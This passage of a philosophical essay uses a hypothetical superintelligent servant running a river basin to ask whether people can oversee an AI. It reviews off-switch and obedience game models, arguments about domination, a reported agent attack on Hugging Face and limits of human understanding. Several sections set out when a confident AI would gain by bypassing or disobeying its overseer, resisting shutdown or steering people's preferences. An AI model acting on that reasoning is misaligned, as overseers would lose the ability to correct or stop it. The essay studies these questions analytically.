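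Lin and colleagues (2026), whose proposal Bodkin and colleagues build on, suggest that oversight is only nominal below a minimum level of understanding. They call this level the Cognitive Integrity Threshold and would test for it with regular checks that people take without AI. For the basin, the threshold would presumably have to vary with the task, since ordering a halt takes much less understanding than knowing when to order one.

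Help from AI may also push people below the threshold. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomized experiments with developers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Bodkin and colleagues report that those who used AI understood the concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and weren't significantly faster on average. An earlier study of essay writing found that people who relied on a language model remembered less of what they had written.

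Beginners learning one library are very different from hydrologists with twenty years' experience, and people might learn more if they used AI differently. But if the effect is general, the gap between the residents and their servant would widen because the residents would become less skilled as the servant became more capable. The residents might have to pay some hydrologists to design small channels without the servant, even though it would design them better, so that somebody could still pass an audit in year twenty.

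## Whether the power to stop a servant keeps its owners free

Residents who could no longer pass an audit might still have a switch that turned the servant off, which they could use without knowing any hydrology. If the switch always worked, the servant could never continue for long with something they refused to allow, and it seems odd to say that they wouldn't be free. Whether they would be depends on what freedom requires, and on whether the switch would still work once the servant was far more capable than they were.

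### Living under a kind master

The republican tradition in political philosophy equates freedom with not having a master. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, recounts an example from Philip Pettit, the tradition's best-known contemporary defender. A rider lets a bridled horse go wherever it likes. Pettit thinks the horse still isn't free, because the rider could pull on the reins at any moment.

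Pettit calls this relationship domination. One party dominates another if it can arbitrarily interfere in the other's choices, whether or not it ever does. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people it affects, as they judge them. A democratic government interferes with its citizens all the time, but it needn't dominate them, because they can challenge its decisions. Pettit thinks every part of society must be able to do so. He also suggests a rough check called the eyeball test, which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery.

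Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this account to superintelligence. Even if alignment succeeded and the system always treated people well, it could still overrule them whenever it wanted to. They would live as they pleased only because it let them, like the pets of a kind owner. Sparrow expects that they would try to please the system and would find it hard to make plans while worrying how it might respond. He concludes that a friendly superintelligence would be disastrous for human freedom, which gives people a strong reason not to build one. He allows that they might sometimes be right to accept such a life, but only if the benefits were spectacular.

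Unlike Danaher's worry about legitimacy, this objection would apply even if the residents fully understood every plan. Sparrow also considers a system much like the basin's servant, one that asks people what they want and then does it. He sees some merit in the idea, but argues that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason", meaning that a government must justify itself in terms its citizens accept, and that they must be able to check its power if they aren't convinced, in the last resort by overthrowing it. He points out that writers on superintelligence assume such a system could defeat human attempts to limit its power, and if they are right, nobody could overthrow it.

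### Whether domination is always bad

Luck accepts for the sake of argument that a friendly superintelligence would dominate people, and asks whether that would be so bad. He compares the superintelligence with God, understood as all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. God could interfere in anyone's choices, and nobody could remove God from power or look God in the eye as an equal. So if Sparrow's argument shows that people shouldn't want a friendly superintelligence to exist, it seems to show that they shouldn't want God to exist either. Anyone who does want God to exist has to reject one of the argument's premises.

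Luck would give up the premise that people should want to be completely free. He imagines two futures in which new technologies make humanity decadent, and people decide to attack any alien civilization that might threaten their life of luxury. In one, their AI can't act against their interests, and they destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the AI can act against their interests and stops them. Luck thinks the second future is better, even though its AI dominates people. He suggests that people should want to be *optimally* free, that is, as free as they can be while something has the power to interfere with them when interference is right. He finds support in Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should be able to dominate their children, because children raised without domination would lack adequate care and intimacy.

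Luck's example makes a good case for stopping the attack, but people can often prevent atrocities without accepting a master. Citizens can pass a law against attacking their neighbours and have the police enforce it, and on Pettit's view this needn't dominate them, because they control the law. A dominator is necessary in Luck's case only because everyone has become corrupt and would repeal such a law. The basin's residents might reasonably worry about becoming corrupt too, but they would be giving up control every year to guard against something that would very rarely happen.

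God is good by definition, so the comparison with God also assumes away the residents' main difficulty, which is judging from evidence whether the servant is good. Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate people, and he grants that children are vulnerable in ways that adults aren't. Even if he is right about everything else, his argument shows only that the residents, who still wouldn't be in charge, might not mind having a master.

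### Power over people and power to do things

A servant can be much more capable than its owners without ruling them. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes power over people, the ability to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't, from power to do things, the capacity to perform a wide range of actions. Gaining illegitimate power over someone leaves them worse off, but a researcher who gains the power to cure cancer may become rich while her patients also become able to do more. Even power over people can be benign, as in Bales's example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit.

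The servant's skill at designing dams gives it power to do things. Controlling the sluice gates would also give it power over people, because it could cut off a village's water until the village obeyed. The residents could therefore accept its designs and control the gates themselves. Power over people may depend heavily on what people connect the system to, although Sparrow treats it as something that comes with superintelligence.

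But the two kinds of power are hard to keep apart. Bales notes that anyone who changes the physical world also changes the conditions in which other people live. A dam that the servant designs and people build will determine for generations which fields get water. Bales also describes a future in which people live well on Earth while AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the galaxy. He calls this disenfranchisement, because humanity would have lost its influence over the overall direction of civilization. He is mainly concerned with AI systems that don't care whether people flourish, so many of his reasons for expecting them to seize power don't apply to an aligned servant. But even with an aligned servant, the residents could have good homes and plenty of water and still have very little influence over what the basin becomes.

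### What a switch would have to do

If the residents had a reliable off switch, the servant could no longer defeat every limit on its power. It could interfere in their lives only as long as they allowed it, so Sparrow would need a different argument to show that the servant dominated them.

If the switch is reliable only because the servant is too well-meaning to disable it, the residents still depend on the servant's goodwill, and Sparrow's objection still applies. He thinks freedom would require a system that *couldn't* act against people's interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that people could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and isn't sure that a system with that limit would be a genuine agent. Luck replies to the second point that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and nobody thinks this stops them being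 agents. That seems right, and the residents wouldn't need the system to be a genuine agent if it managed the river well. The doubt about whether people could impose the limit is more serious.

Who holds the switch also matters. If only the town council can use it, the council may be free while the valley households are at the mercy of a council with a superintelligent servant. Pettit's requirement that everyone be able to challenge a decision suggests that the households also need a way to stop work, perhaps through a court. This would raise the same problem as letting them withdraw consent.

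The residents must also be able to switch the servant off without serious harm to themselves. If the pumps, hospitals and food deliveries all come to depend on it, switching it off might do more harm than almost anything it was likely to do. The residents could keep enough people trained to run the basin by hand, but this would look more like a waste of money with each year that passed without an emergency.

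### Why a servant might resist correction

Researchers call an AI system corrigible if it lets people modify it or turn it off. Most goals give a system some reason to resist this. Even a machine with no fear of death could avoid being turned off in order to finish its task because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues studied how to change a system's goals so that it would be indifferent to being switched off. This removes its reason to resist but gives it no reason to keep the switch working.

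Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, look for a positive reason for a machine to let a person switch it off. They imagine a machine that wants whatever is good for a particular person but isn't sure what that is. When it considers an act, it can go ahead without asking, switch itself off, or tell her what it proposes and wait for her to permit the act or turn it off.

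If she always knows what is good for her and chooses accordingly, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives. If she permits the act, it must be good for her, and if she turns the machine off, it has avoided doing harm. The machine therefore learns something from her decision that it wouldn't learn from an accidental power cut. As long as it is unsure whether the act is good or bad, it has a reason to leave the switch alone.

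People also make mistakes, and an example shows how much these matter. Suppose the servant thinks there is a 60% chance that an act is worth +10 to the residents and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Now suppose the overseer judges correctly with probability *p*, whether the act is good or bad. The servant gains 10 when the act is good and she permits it, and loses 10 when it is bad and she permits it by mistake. Deferring to her is therefore worth

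0.6 × *p* × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − *p*) × 10 = 10*p* − 4.

Deferring to her has a value of 6 if she is always right and 5 if she is right 90% of the time. At 60% the value is 2, the same as acting without asking, so deferring is better only if she is right more than 60% of the time.

In general, if the servant gives an act a probability *q* (at least one half) of being good, and the stakes are still +10 and −10, deferring has an expected payoff 10(*p* − *q*) higher than acting. Deferring is therefore better only if the overseer is right more often than the servant expects to be. The following figures are for an overseer who is right 95% of the time.

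| Servant's confidence that the act is good | Value of acting without asking | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 |
| 99.9% | 9.98 | 9.49 |

A servant that was usually unsure would welcome this overseer, but a highly confident one would expect to do better by bypassing her, even though she is rarely wrong and it wants only what is good for the residents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. A superintelligence might consider an experienced hydrologist just as unfit to have one.

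Deferring becomes more worthwhile when a mistake would do much more harm than a success would do good. Suppose the servant is 99% sure that a plan is worth +10, but there is a 1% chance that it is worth −900. Acting without asking is worth only 0.9 on average, and deferring is better if the overseer is right more than about 52% of the time. So the residents' veto could be most valuable for decisions that might go disastrously wrong. But approving everything wouldn't be enough, because the overseer must be right that often about bad plans as well as good ones.

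Designers might try to make the servant less sure of itself. *The Off-Switch Game* shows that a machine more uncertain than its evidence warrants does less good for the person it serves. This loss grows as the machine has more actions to choose from, and a servant planning for a whole river basin would have an enormous number. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also describes the need to balance the machine's uncertainty against the person's irrationality. Making the servant too uncertain would also be an odd way to keep a superintelligence safe, because it would require the servant to be wrong about how much it knew.

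### When the servant knows things the overseer doesn't

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that even a machine helping a perfectly rational person should sometimes not defer to her.

In their example, a woman asks an AI assistant to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether the code it has obtained suits the old version or the new one, and she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

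| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best policy is to refuse when she has version 1.0 and agree when she has version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The two of them do better, averaging 1.75, if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, because old code at worst fails harmlessly, while new code can crash her computer. They do worse when the assistant always asks because she has to answer without knowing which code it has, not because she reasons badly.

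Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. A servant that understood both the river and the residents' wishes would be close to the second case. Giving the person more information, or letting the two communicate a little, can make the best machine defer less often. If the servant could tell the residents everything it knew, it could leave every decision to them without loss. But they can't take in everything it knows about the basin, and a summary doesn't guarantee the same result.

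### Obedience to people who make mistakes

The servant also has to decide what to do with orders it thinks are mistaken. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses a person's orders as evidence of what she wants, then does whatever seems best for her. If her orders are always best for her, the two robots behave identically. If she makes mistakes, the second robot does better on average, and in the long run it follows her orders only when they are the best available. The more mistakes she makes, the more she eventually gains from the second robot's disobedience, though the robot also takes longer to learn what she wants.

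This assumes that the robot has the right idea of what she might care about. In simulations, Milli and colleagues removed some relevant considerations from the robot's model of her preferences. The robot then disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant considerations did much less harm, because the robot became more obedient and still eventually did as well as possible.

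Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for the robot to notice the problem. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks how often its model of the person can explain the orders. If many orders look senseless, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should continue to obey. Suppose the residents keep rejecting good plans that would flood one meadow. The servant could decide that the residents are bad at judging plans, or it could suspect that the meadow matters to them in a way it hasn't understood. Milli and colleagues think robots should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

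### Whether a veto is worth its cost

With the overseer in the first table, a servant that was 99% confident would lose 0.4 of 9.8 points by deferring, or about 4% of the value of each act. The residents might happily accept that loss to avoid having a master. People accept a similar loss when they hold elections, knowing that a panel of experts might sometimes choose better policies.

An aligned servant could take this preference into account. If having the last word was worth more than 0.4 points to the residents, deferring would be better even by the servant's own calculation. But their freedom would then depend on how much the servant thought they valued it. They would be more secure if it deferred as a fixed rule, even when it expected to do better by acting alone. Residents who cared nothing for freedom would still have a reason to want this rule, because the 99% is the servant's own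 estimate. An unnoticed flaw in its training could leave it just as confident but right much less often.

But a veto may be worth very little to people who can't judge what they are vetoing. If a resident approves every plan, deferring to her gives the same results as not asking her. If she tosses a coin, the basin loses half the expected value of every act and is no better protected than if the servant carried out a random half of its plans without asking. Pettit thinks people control a decision if they can contest it when they find that it doesn't serve their interests, but these residents have no way to find that out. Rost's argument that correction depends on evaluation supports the same conclusion.

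The servant might also influence how its owners use their veto without interfering with the switch, just as it might influence their consent. Bales mentions that someone can exercise power by shaping other people's beliefs and preferences. Anyone reading the record would then see a population that could have refused at any time and never wanted to.

Even so, a veto used with little understanding protects people from some things. The farmer knows that she doesn't want to leave her valley, and if the servant must stop when she refuses, nobody can remove her, as they could a pet, just by claiming to know better. But the veto limits the servant's power over her and does much less to help her shape the basin herself. For that, the residents would have to be able to propose changes and tell whether the servant had carried them out properly, which again requires some ability to evaluate what it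 does.

### Asking only when it matters

The residents couldn't review every small decision the servant made, so it would have to ask about some and not others. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model this as a series of steps. At each step, the AI chooses whether to act or ask, and the person simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee it. She can change or stop the act only if the AI asks and she has chosen to oversee. They designed the model this way to study when an AI would choose to defer.

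Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, whenever the AI benefits from acting instead of asking, the person is no worse off. One condition is that a single shared measure rises or falls by exactly as much as either side gains or loses by changing its own behaviour. The other is that, apart from this shared measure, the person doesn't benefit from being asked. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the AI and the person the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe acts and small ones for asking and overseeing. The result is then almost true by definition, because anything that is better for one is better for the other. In a weaker version of the result, the two sides' interests can differ by up to some amount, and the person benefits when the AI gains more than twice that amount from acting.

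The second condition is awkward for anyone who agrees with Pettit, because it rules out people who value being asked for its own sake, unless designers include that value in the shared reward. The reward in the experiments only penalizes asking. The designers also have to specify which acts are unsafe before the AI can learn when to ask, so their list would again leave out any harm nobody had thought of.

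In one experiment, an AI had learned an efficient route across a grid before the researchers put lava in its way. The simulated overseer could recognize lava but knew nothing about the destination. She corrected the AI by choosing a safe move at random. After training, the AI reached its goal without entering the lava, and the two sides intervened in only about 28% of cases. The less capable overseer could protect herself here because she needed to recognize danger but not to know the right route. In a second experiment, which used scenarios such as giving guests access to a smart lock, the AI asked 99.4% of the time at risky points and 3.9% of the time at safe ones. But the overseer was another language model, and the researchers had already marked which points were risky.

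Overman and Bayati designed the game around the danger that people may lose control of an AI without any rebellion, because they trust it too much or because its decisions become too many or too complex to oversee. An off switch gives little protection against this, since people can stop only what they notice. OpenAI says its agents probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face on July 11–13, 2026, but that it didn't discover this until July 20. In the basin, a week might be long enough to drain a reservoir, so the residents would need gauges and alarms that worked without the servant, and someone to monitor them at all hours.

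## Whether some ideas are beyond human understanding

Gauges could show the residents that a reservoir was draining, but the residents would need to understand something about the plan to know whether the reservoir should be draining. How much they could learn depends on how their minds differ from the servant's. If they lack only time, memory and good teaching, patient explanation and better tools may be enough. If the plan relies on an idea that a human mind can't grasp, only people with altered minds could follow it.

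The unnamed property of soils, prices and migration might be either kind of idea. The residents couldn't tell which just from the fact that nobody understood it yet.

### Deutsch's case that people can understand anything

In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Dwarkesh Patel asked the physicist why he expects AI not to be fundamentally more intelligent than people. Deutsch thinks people are universal explainers, able in principle to understand anything that any other being can. He has two arguments for this, one about computation and one about explanation.

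The argument about computation is fairly uncontroversial. A person with enough paper and patience can carry out any computer program one instruction at a time, so only speed and memory limit what people can compute. Deutsch adds that people could increase both with the same technology used to build a faster machine.

Someone can carry out a computation without understanding it. Suppose a chess program executes ten billion instructions to choose a move. A child who carried out one instruction every ten seconds would finish in a little over 3,000 years, and would have found a superb move without knowing why it was good.

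Deutsch also has to show that no concept is inherently beyond people. He mentions Martin Rees, who thinks extraterrestrials might understand things people can't, just as apes can't understand quantum mechanics. Rees thinks extra memory and speed wouldn't help people, because the extraterrestrials' brains would be specially adapted to those concepts. Deutsch replies that a specialized part of a brain can only be another computer. It exchanges signals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device that sent the same signals would do the same job. He thinks such a device could let someone born without the capacity for love feel it.

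This reply helps the residents less than it first seems to, because adding a device to someone's brain is enhancement. Even if Deutsch is right that people can eventually understand any idea, the farmer might be unable to understand this one with the brain she has.

Deutsch doubts that brains differ much in this way. Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults had scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, they lack knowledge and a culture that makes use of it, and that they could acquire both if they wanted to badly enough. He said his relatives had quickly learned languages they never meant to speak when they were forced to migrate. Patel objected that identical twins have similar IQ scores even when different families raise them, which suggests that biology matters more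 than Deutsch allows.

Deutsch thinks an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone first made intricate changes to its neurons. If so, a brain that can compute anything doesn't guarantee understanding, since apes have one and still can't learn physics. The difference must lie in the program the brain runs, and Deutsch believes the human program has no upper limit. He denies that animals have even a limited form of the creativity that produces explanations. When Patel described a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping on the handle, Deutsch attributed this to sophisticated instincts. But if cats do have a little creativity, people might just have more of it, and a superintelligence more still.

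Deutsch also argues that anyone who calls something unknowable should explain why, because otherwise they could say the same about any unsolved problem. This is a good reason for the residents not to give up on the unnamed property after a few failed lessons, but it doesn't show that the lessons will eventually work.

### McGinn's case that some ideas are closed to people

The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), calls a mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if that mind can't form the concepts needed to understand it. Monkeys, for example, presumably can't grasp the concept of an electron. Human minds are also products of biology, so McGinn thinks it would be surprising if they had no such limits.

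He asks readers to imagine a mind whose ideas are all copies of things it has perceived. It could never form the idea of an atom, so it couldn't understand anything that atoms explain. It might still notice that these things needed an explanation, and would then be permanently puzzled.

McGinn is sure that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces conscious experience, but he thinks people will never grasp what that property is. Introspection makes people aware of their experiences but doesn't show them how those experiences depend on the brain. A full theory of consciousness would also have to explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation. McGinn argues that understanding such a theory would involve grasping what that experience is like, which he thinks people can't do.

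McGinn admits that centuries of failure are only suggestive. He also notes that John Locke thought people could never have a true science of matter, and that Locke now seems to have been wrong. The philosopher Diana Pérez finds McGinn's arguments inconclusive, especially those that rely on the mind being divided into specialized modules.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses two kinds of understanding. People have representational understanding when they have an accurate theory of something, and psychological understanding when the theory makes intuitive sense to them. McGinn's evidence is that consciousness baffles people, which shows at most that the true theory of consciousness would never make intuitive sense to them, though scientists might still find, test and use it.

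Vlerick and Boudry use quantum physics as their example. According to the theory, a particle can be in two places at once. Perhaps nobody can picture this, but physicists can still use the equations to describe how particles behave. Conversely, Earth-centred astronomy made sense to people for centuries but was false. Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn hasn't shown that anything is beyond human understanding, but they don't claim to have shown that people can understand everything.

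In the basin, the servant might give the residents a formula for calculating the unnamed property from soil samples and price records, and they could use it to forecast which villages would shrink. They could teach the formula in schools and improve it, even if nobody ever felt they saw what the property was. They should also be wary if the servant's explanation suddenly makes sense to everyone, because they could only find out whether they had understood it by making predictions with it.

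### Explanations that leave nothing out

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, claims that a superintelligence will make some decisions that nobody can explain in a way that is both comprehensible and 100% accurate. His simplest example is a system that approves or refuses loans after weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. The applicant learns nothing useful from a list of all hundred weights, but an explanation that gives only the two most important facts leaves out 98 others that contributed to the decision.

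Yampolskiy supports this with a result about data compression. There are eight strings of three binary digits but only seven shorter strings (four of two digits, two of one, and the empty string), so no method can give every three-digit string its own shorter code. The same is true at every length. He treats a decision, together with the data and the model behind it, as one long string. Some strings have no shorter version that keeps all the information, so he concludes that some decisions have no simpler explanation that is completely accurate.

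The mathematics is right, but an explanation doesn't need to be 100% accurate. A doctor who blames a heart attack on a blocked artery ignores nearly every molecule in the patient's body, and this is part of what makes the explanation good. A short explanation is enough if the details it omits would not have changed the outcome. This would be true if an applicant's debts were so large that the system would have refused her whatever the other 98 facts were. If her debts were moderate and many small facts together led to the refusal, the same explanation would mislead her. The servant could at least tell the residents which of these situations they were in, though they would need a way to test its answer.

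Yampolskiy notes that his argument applies equally when the listener is another AI, so the residents couldn't escape this problem by becoming more intelligent. Any summary has this limit, and a mind could do without one only by taking in the whole model.

Like Rost, he uses "incomprehensibility" to mean a limit in the listener, who may be unable to fully understand even an accurate explanation. He compares this to an adult telling a five-year-old where babies come from by talking about a seed and an egg instead of DNA. He also suggests that nobody could understand a concept that required an IQ above 250, because no one has ever scored that high.

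The comparison with IQ is weak because IQ scores rank people against one another, so it isn't clear what it would mean for a concept to require a particular score. The five-year-old is a better example, but she can learn about DNA when she is fifteen. Her brain will have matured by then, though, and the adult residents can't count on a similar change.

Yampolskiy also appeals to the theory of computation, in which simple machines can't recognize some patterns that more complex ones can. For example, a machine with a small fixed memory can't check whether the brackets match in formulas of every length, because the number of open brackets can exceed what it can store. But it could do this with an unlimited supply of paper, so the example seems to support Deutsch, since it shows only a limit of memory, which people can extend by writing things down. Yampolskiy reasonably replies that human computation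 is much more restricted in practice than in theory, and the practical limits are the ones that matter to residents voting next spring.

### How much further a superintelligence might go

The gap between human and superintelligent understanding may not be very large. Conitzer, whose ant memoirs assume an enormous gap, considers the possibility that there is "not much further to go". A superintelligence might understand every topic about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study, perhaps with help from AI. Or it might take several generations of people to reach that level. In either case, people could contribute usefully to decisions if they worked hard and had help.

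Conitzer considers two reasons to believe this hypothesis. One is that human intelligence may already be close to a local maximum, meaning that no small change to its design would improve it much. He finds this implausible because humans appeared so recently, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had reached a peak just before people began building AI. The other is that language, culture and help from AI may let human understanding keep growing. He finds this more plausible, but it leads to his hypothesis only if nothing significant is fundamentally beyond what people can learn, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that.

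He even sees some evidence against it. A century after physicists developed quantum theory, people don't seem to be getting much closer to understanding it intuitively. McGinn similarly suggests that parts of quantum theory may lie just inside the limits of what people can comprehend.

Vlerick and Boudry draw nearly the opposite lesson from quantum physics, because physicists use it so successfully. Both readings seem partly right. Quantum physics shows that people can master a theory they can't picture, but also that a hundred years of effort may not make it intuitive. If the servant's ideas were like this, the residents could probably learn to calculate with them. Without intuition, though, they might find it much harder to tell when a calculation had stopped making sense.

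Even if Conitzer's optimistic hypothesis were true, the residents couldn't in practice spend a lifetime studying before they voted on a forty-year plan. They could divide the topics among themselves, with one person studying soils, another prices and another migration, but the reason for the plan might depend on how these interact. Unlike the servant, which would understand all the topics at once, each specialist would understand one and rely on the others for the rest.

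### Teaching a machine's ideas to grandmasters

Chess offers a way to test whether people can learn ideas from a system that is better than they are. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without human instruction. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players lacked and teach them to four grandmasters. Three were rated between 2700 and 2800, close to the top of the game, and the fourth was rated between 2600 and 2700.

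The researchers looked for concepts in the numbers that AlphaZero's neural network computes as it considers a position. They represented each concept as a direction in the space of these numbers, and searched for directions that distinguished the plans AlphaZero preferred from the ones it rejected. They kept only concepts that they could teach to another AI program and that contained something absent from human games. For each of these, they made puzzles from positions that illustrated the concept well.

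The grandmasters first solved some puzzles without help. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred move and some of its calculations. Finally they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words. Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
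|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | +6 |

Together they improved from 25% to 46%. In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance left a small weakness near the opposing king, which in one continuation made a queen sacrifice worthwhile. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the move clever and explained in his own words why it worked. He had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and solved two of four afterwards.

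This is encouraging, but the study was very small. The fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle. The later puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but afterwards missed its move in another puzzle on the same concept. Schut and colleagues also noticed that grandmasters often mentioned the right move in their comments on the final puzzles but then chose a more familiar one.

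Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that people lack but can grasp. Their results support this for the concepts they taught. But they had discarded concepts they couldn't teach even to another program, and their method could miss concepts that don't correspond to a single direction. The study therefore doesn't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could never learn.

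Evidence from the board game Go covers many more players. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) used a superhuman program to estimate the quality of more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Players made significantly better decisions after superhuman AI arrived. They also played more new moves, which became more strongly associated with good play.

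Professionals may have changed their play for other reasons too, and some may have memorized strong moves without knowing why they were strong. But many probably learned something. Professionals had missed good moves for decades, yet they could use them once a machine had shown that the moves were worth considering. So the fact that people have never thought of an idea is poor evidence that they couldn't understand it.

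### From a chessboard to a river basin

AlphaZero's ideas were new, but they concerned bishops, pawns and kings. Schut and colleagues found that many of them combined familiar concepts in ways that broke the usual human principles. The basin plan might contain many similar ideas, such as removing a dam when standard practice would be to reinforce it. The hydrologists could probably learn these from good examples. The chess study provides much less evidence about whether people could learn an idea that has no familiar parts.

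Chess players also agree on what counts as winning and can replay a position as often as they like, whereas the residents disagree about whether fewer floods are worth the loss of a valley and can dismantle the eastern dam only once. The servant could show them simulated basins, but a pattern that holds in a simulation may not hold in the real basin.

Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct when it matched AlphaZero's, so they measured how well the grandmasters learned from the machine. They didn't test whether the grandmasters could catch its mistakes, which an overseer would need to do. A future study could mix in attractive but unsound plans and ask grandmasters to identify them. If they learned the bad plans as readily as the good ones, the lessons would have improved their ability to learn from the machine but not to oversee it. A servant that taught the residents its own way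 of thinking might leave them less able to notice what was wrong with it.

### How much understanding an overseer needs

If the residents followed every step of the plan, they could find a false one, but they might still not know what the plan was for, as the team with forty thousand sound steps discovered. Following every step is also more than people usually ask for. The grandmaster understood why the bishop should provoke the pawn without examining every continuation AlphaZero had considered.

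Grasping the main reasons is more useful for most decisions. A resident who knows that the eastern dam must be removed because it traps silt can ask whether a channel around the dam would work instead. If the silt turns out to be contaminated, she can see that the case for removal is weaker. She can do neither if she has only checked the arithmetic. But the reasons she is given must be the real ones, and those may involve concepts she lacks.

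A less demanding option is for the residents to know what would count against the plan. The servant might predict that, if the plan is working, the lower fields will gain at least two centimetres of silt by year six and wells near the river will fall by no more than a metre. The residents could measure both without understanding how the plan works. If the silt didn't arrive, they could refuse to flood the valley in year twelve. They would need to agree on these tests beforehand, include some suggested by a rival adviser, and schedule enough of them before the irreversible steps.

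Even a cognitively closed mind could do some of this. McGinn's imagined mind that can't conceive of atoms could still check whether a chemist's powder dissolved as she predicted. If she were repeatedly wrong, it would have good reason to stop trusting her. So the residents may still be able to judge at least part of the plan when it relies on an idea they can't understand, provided the idea concerns only how the plan works.

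The residents could use tests like these to evaluate the plan over time. Correcting it would take more understanding, because they could learn from a missed target that something had failed, but not what to do next. If they had only the list of tests, they could do little except stop the work or ask the servant for another plan. Someone who understood the main reasons for the plan might see that a smaller dam would solve the problem.

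Such tests also work only if the residents can recognize a bad result. They can recognize a dry well, but perhaps not a harm they have no word for, and measuring the outcome more carefully wouldn't help them recognize it.
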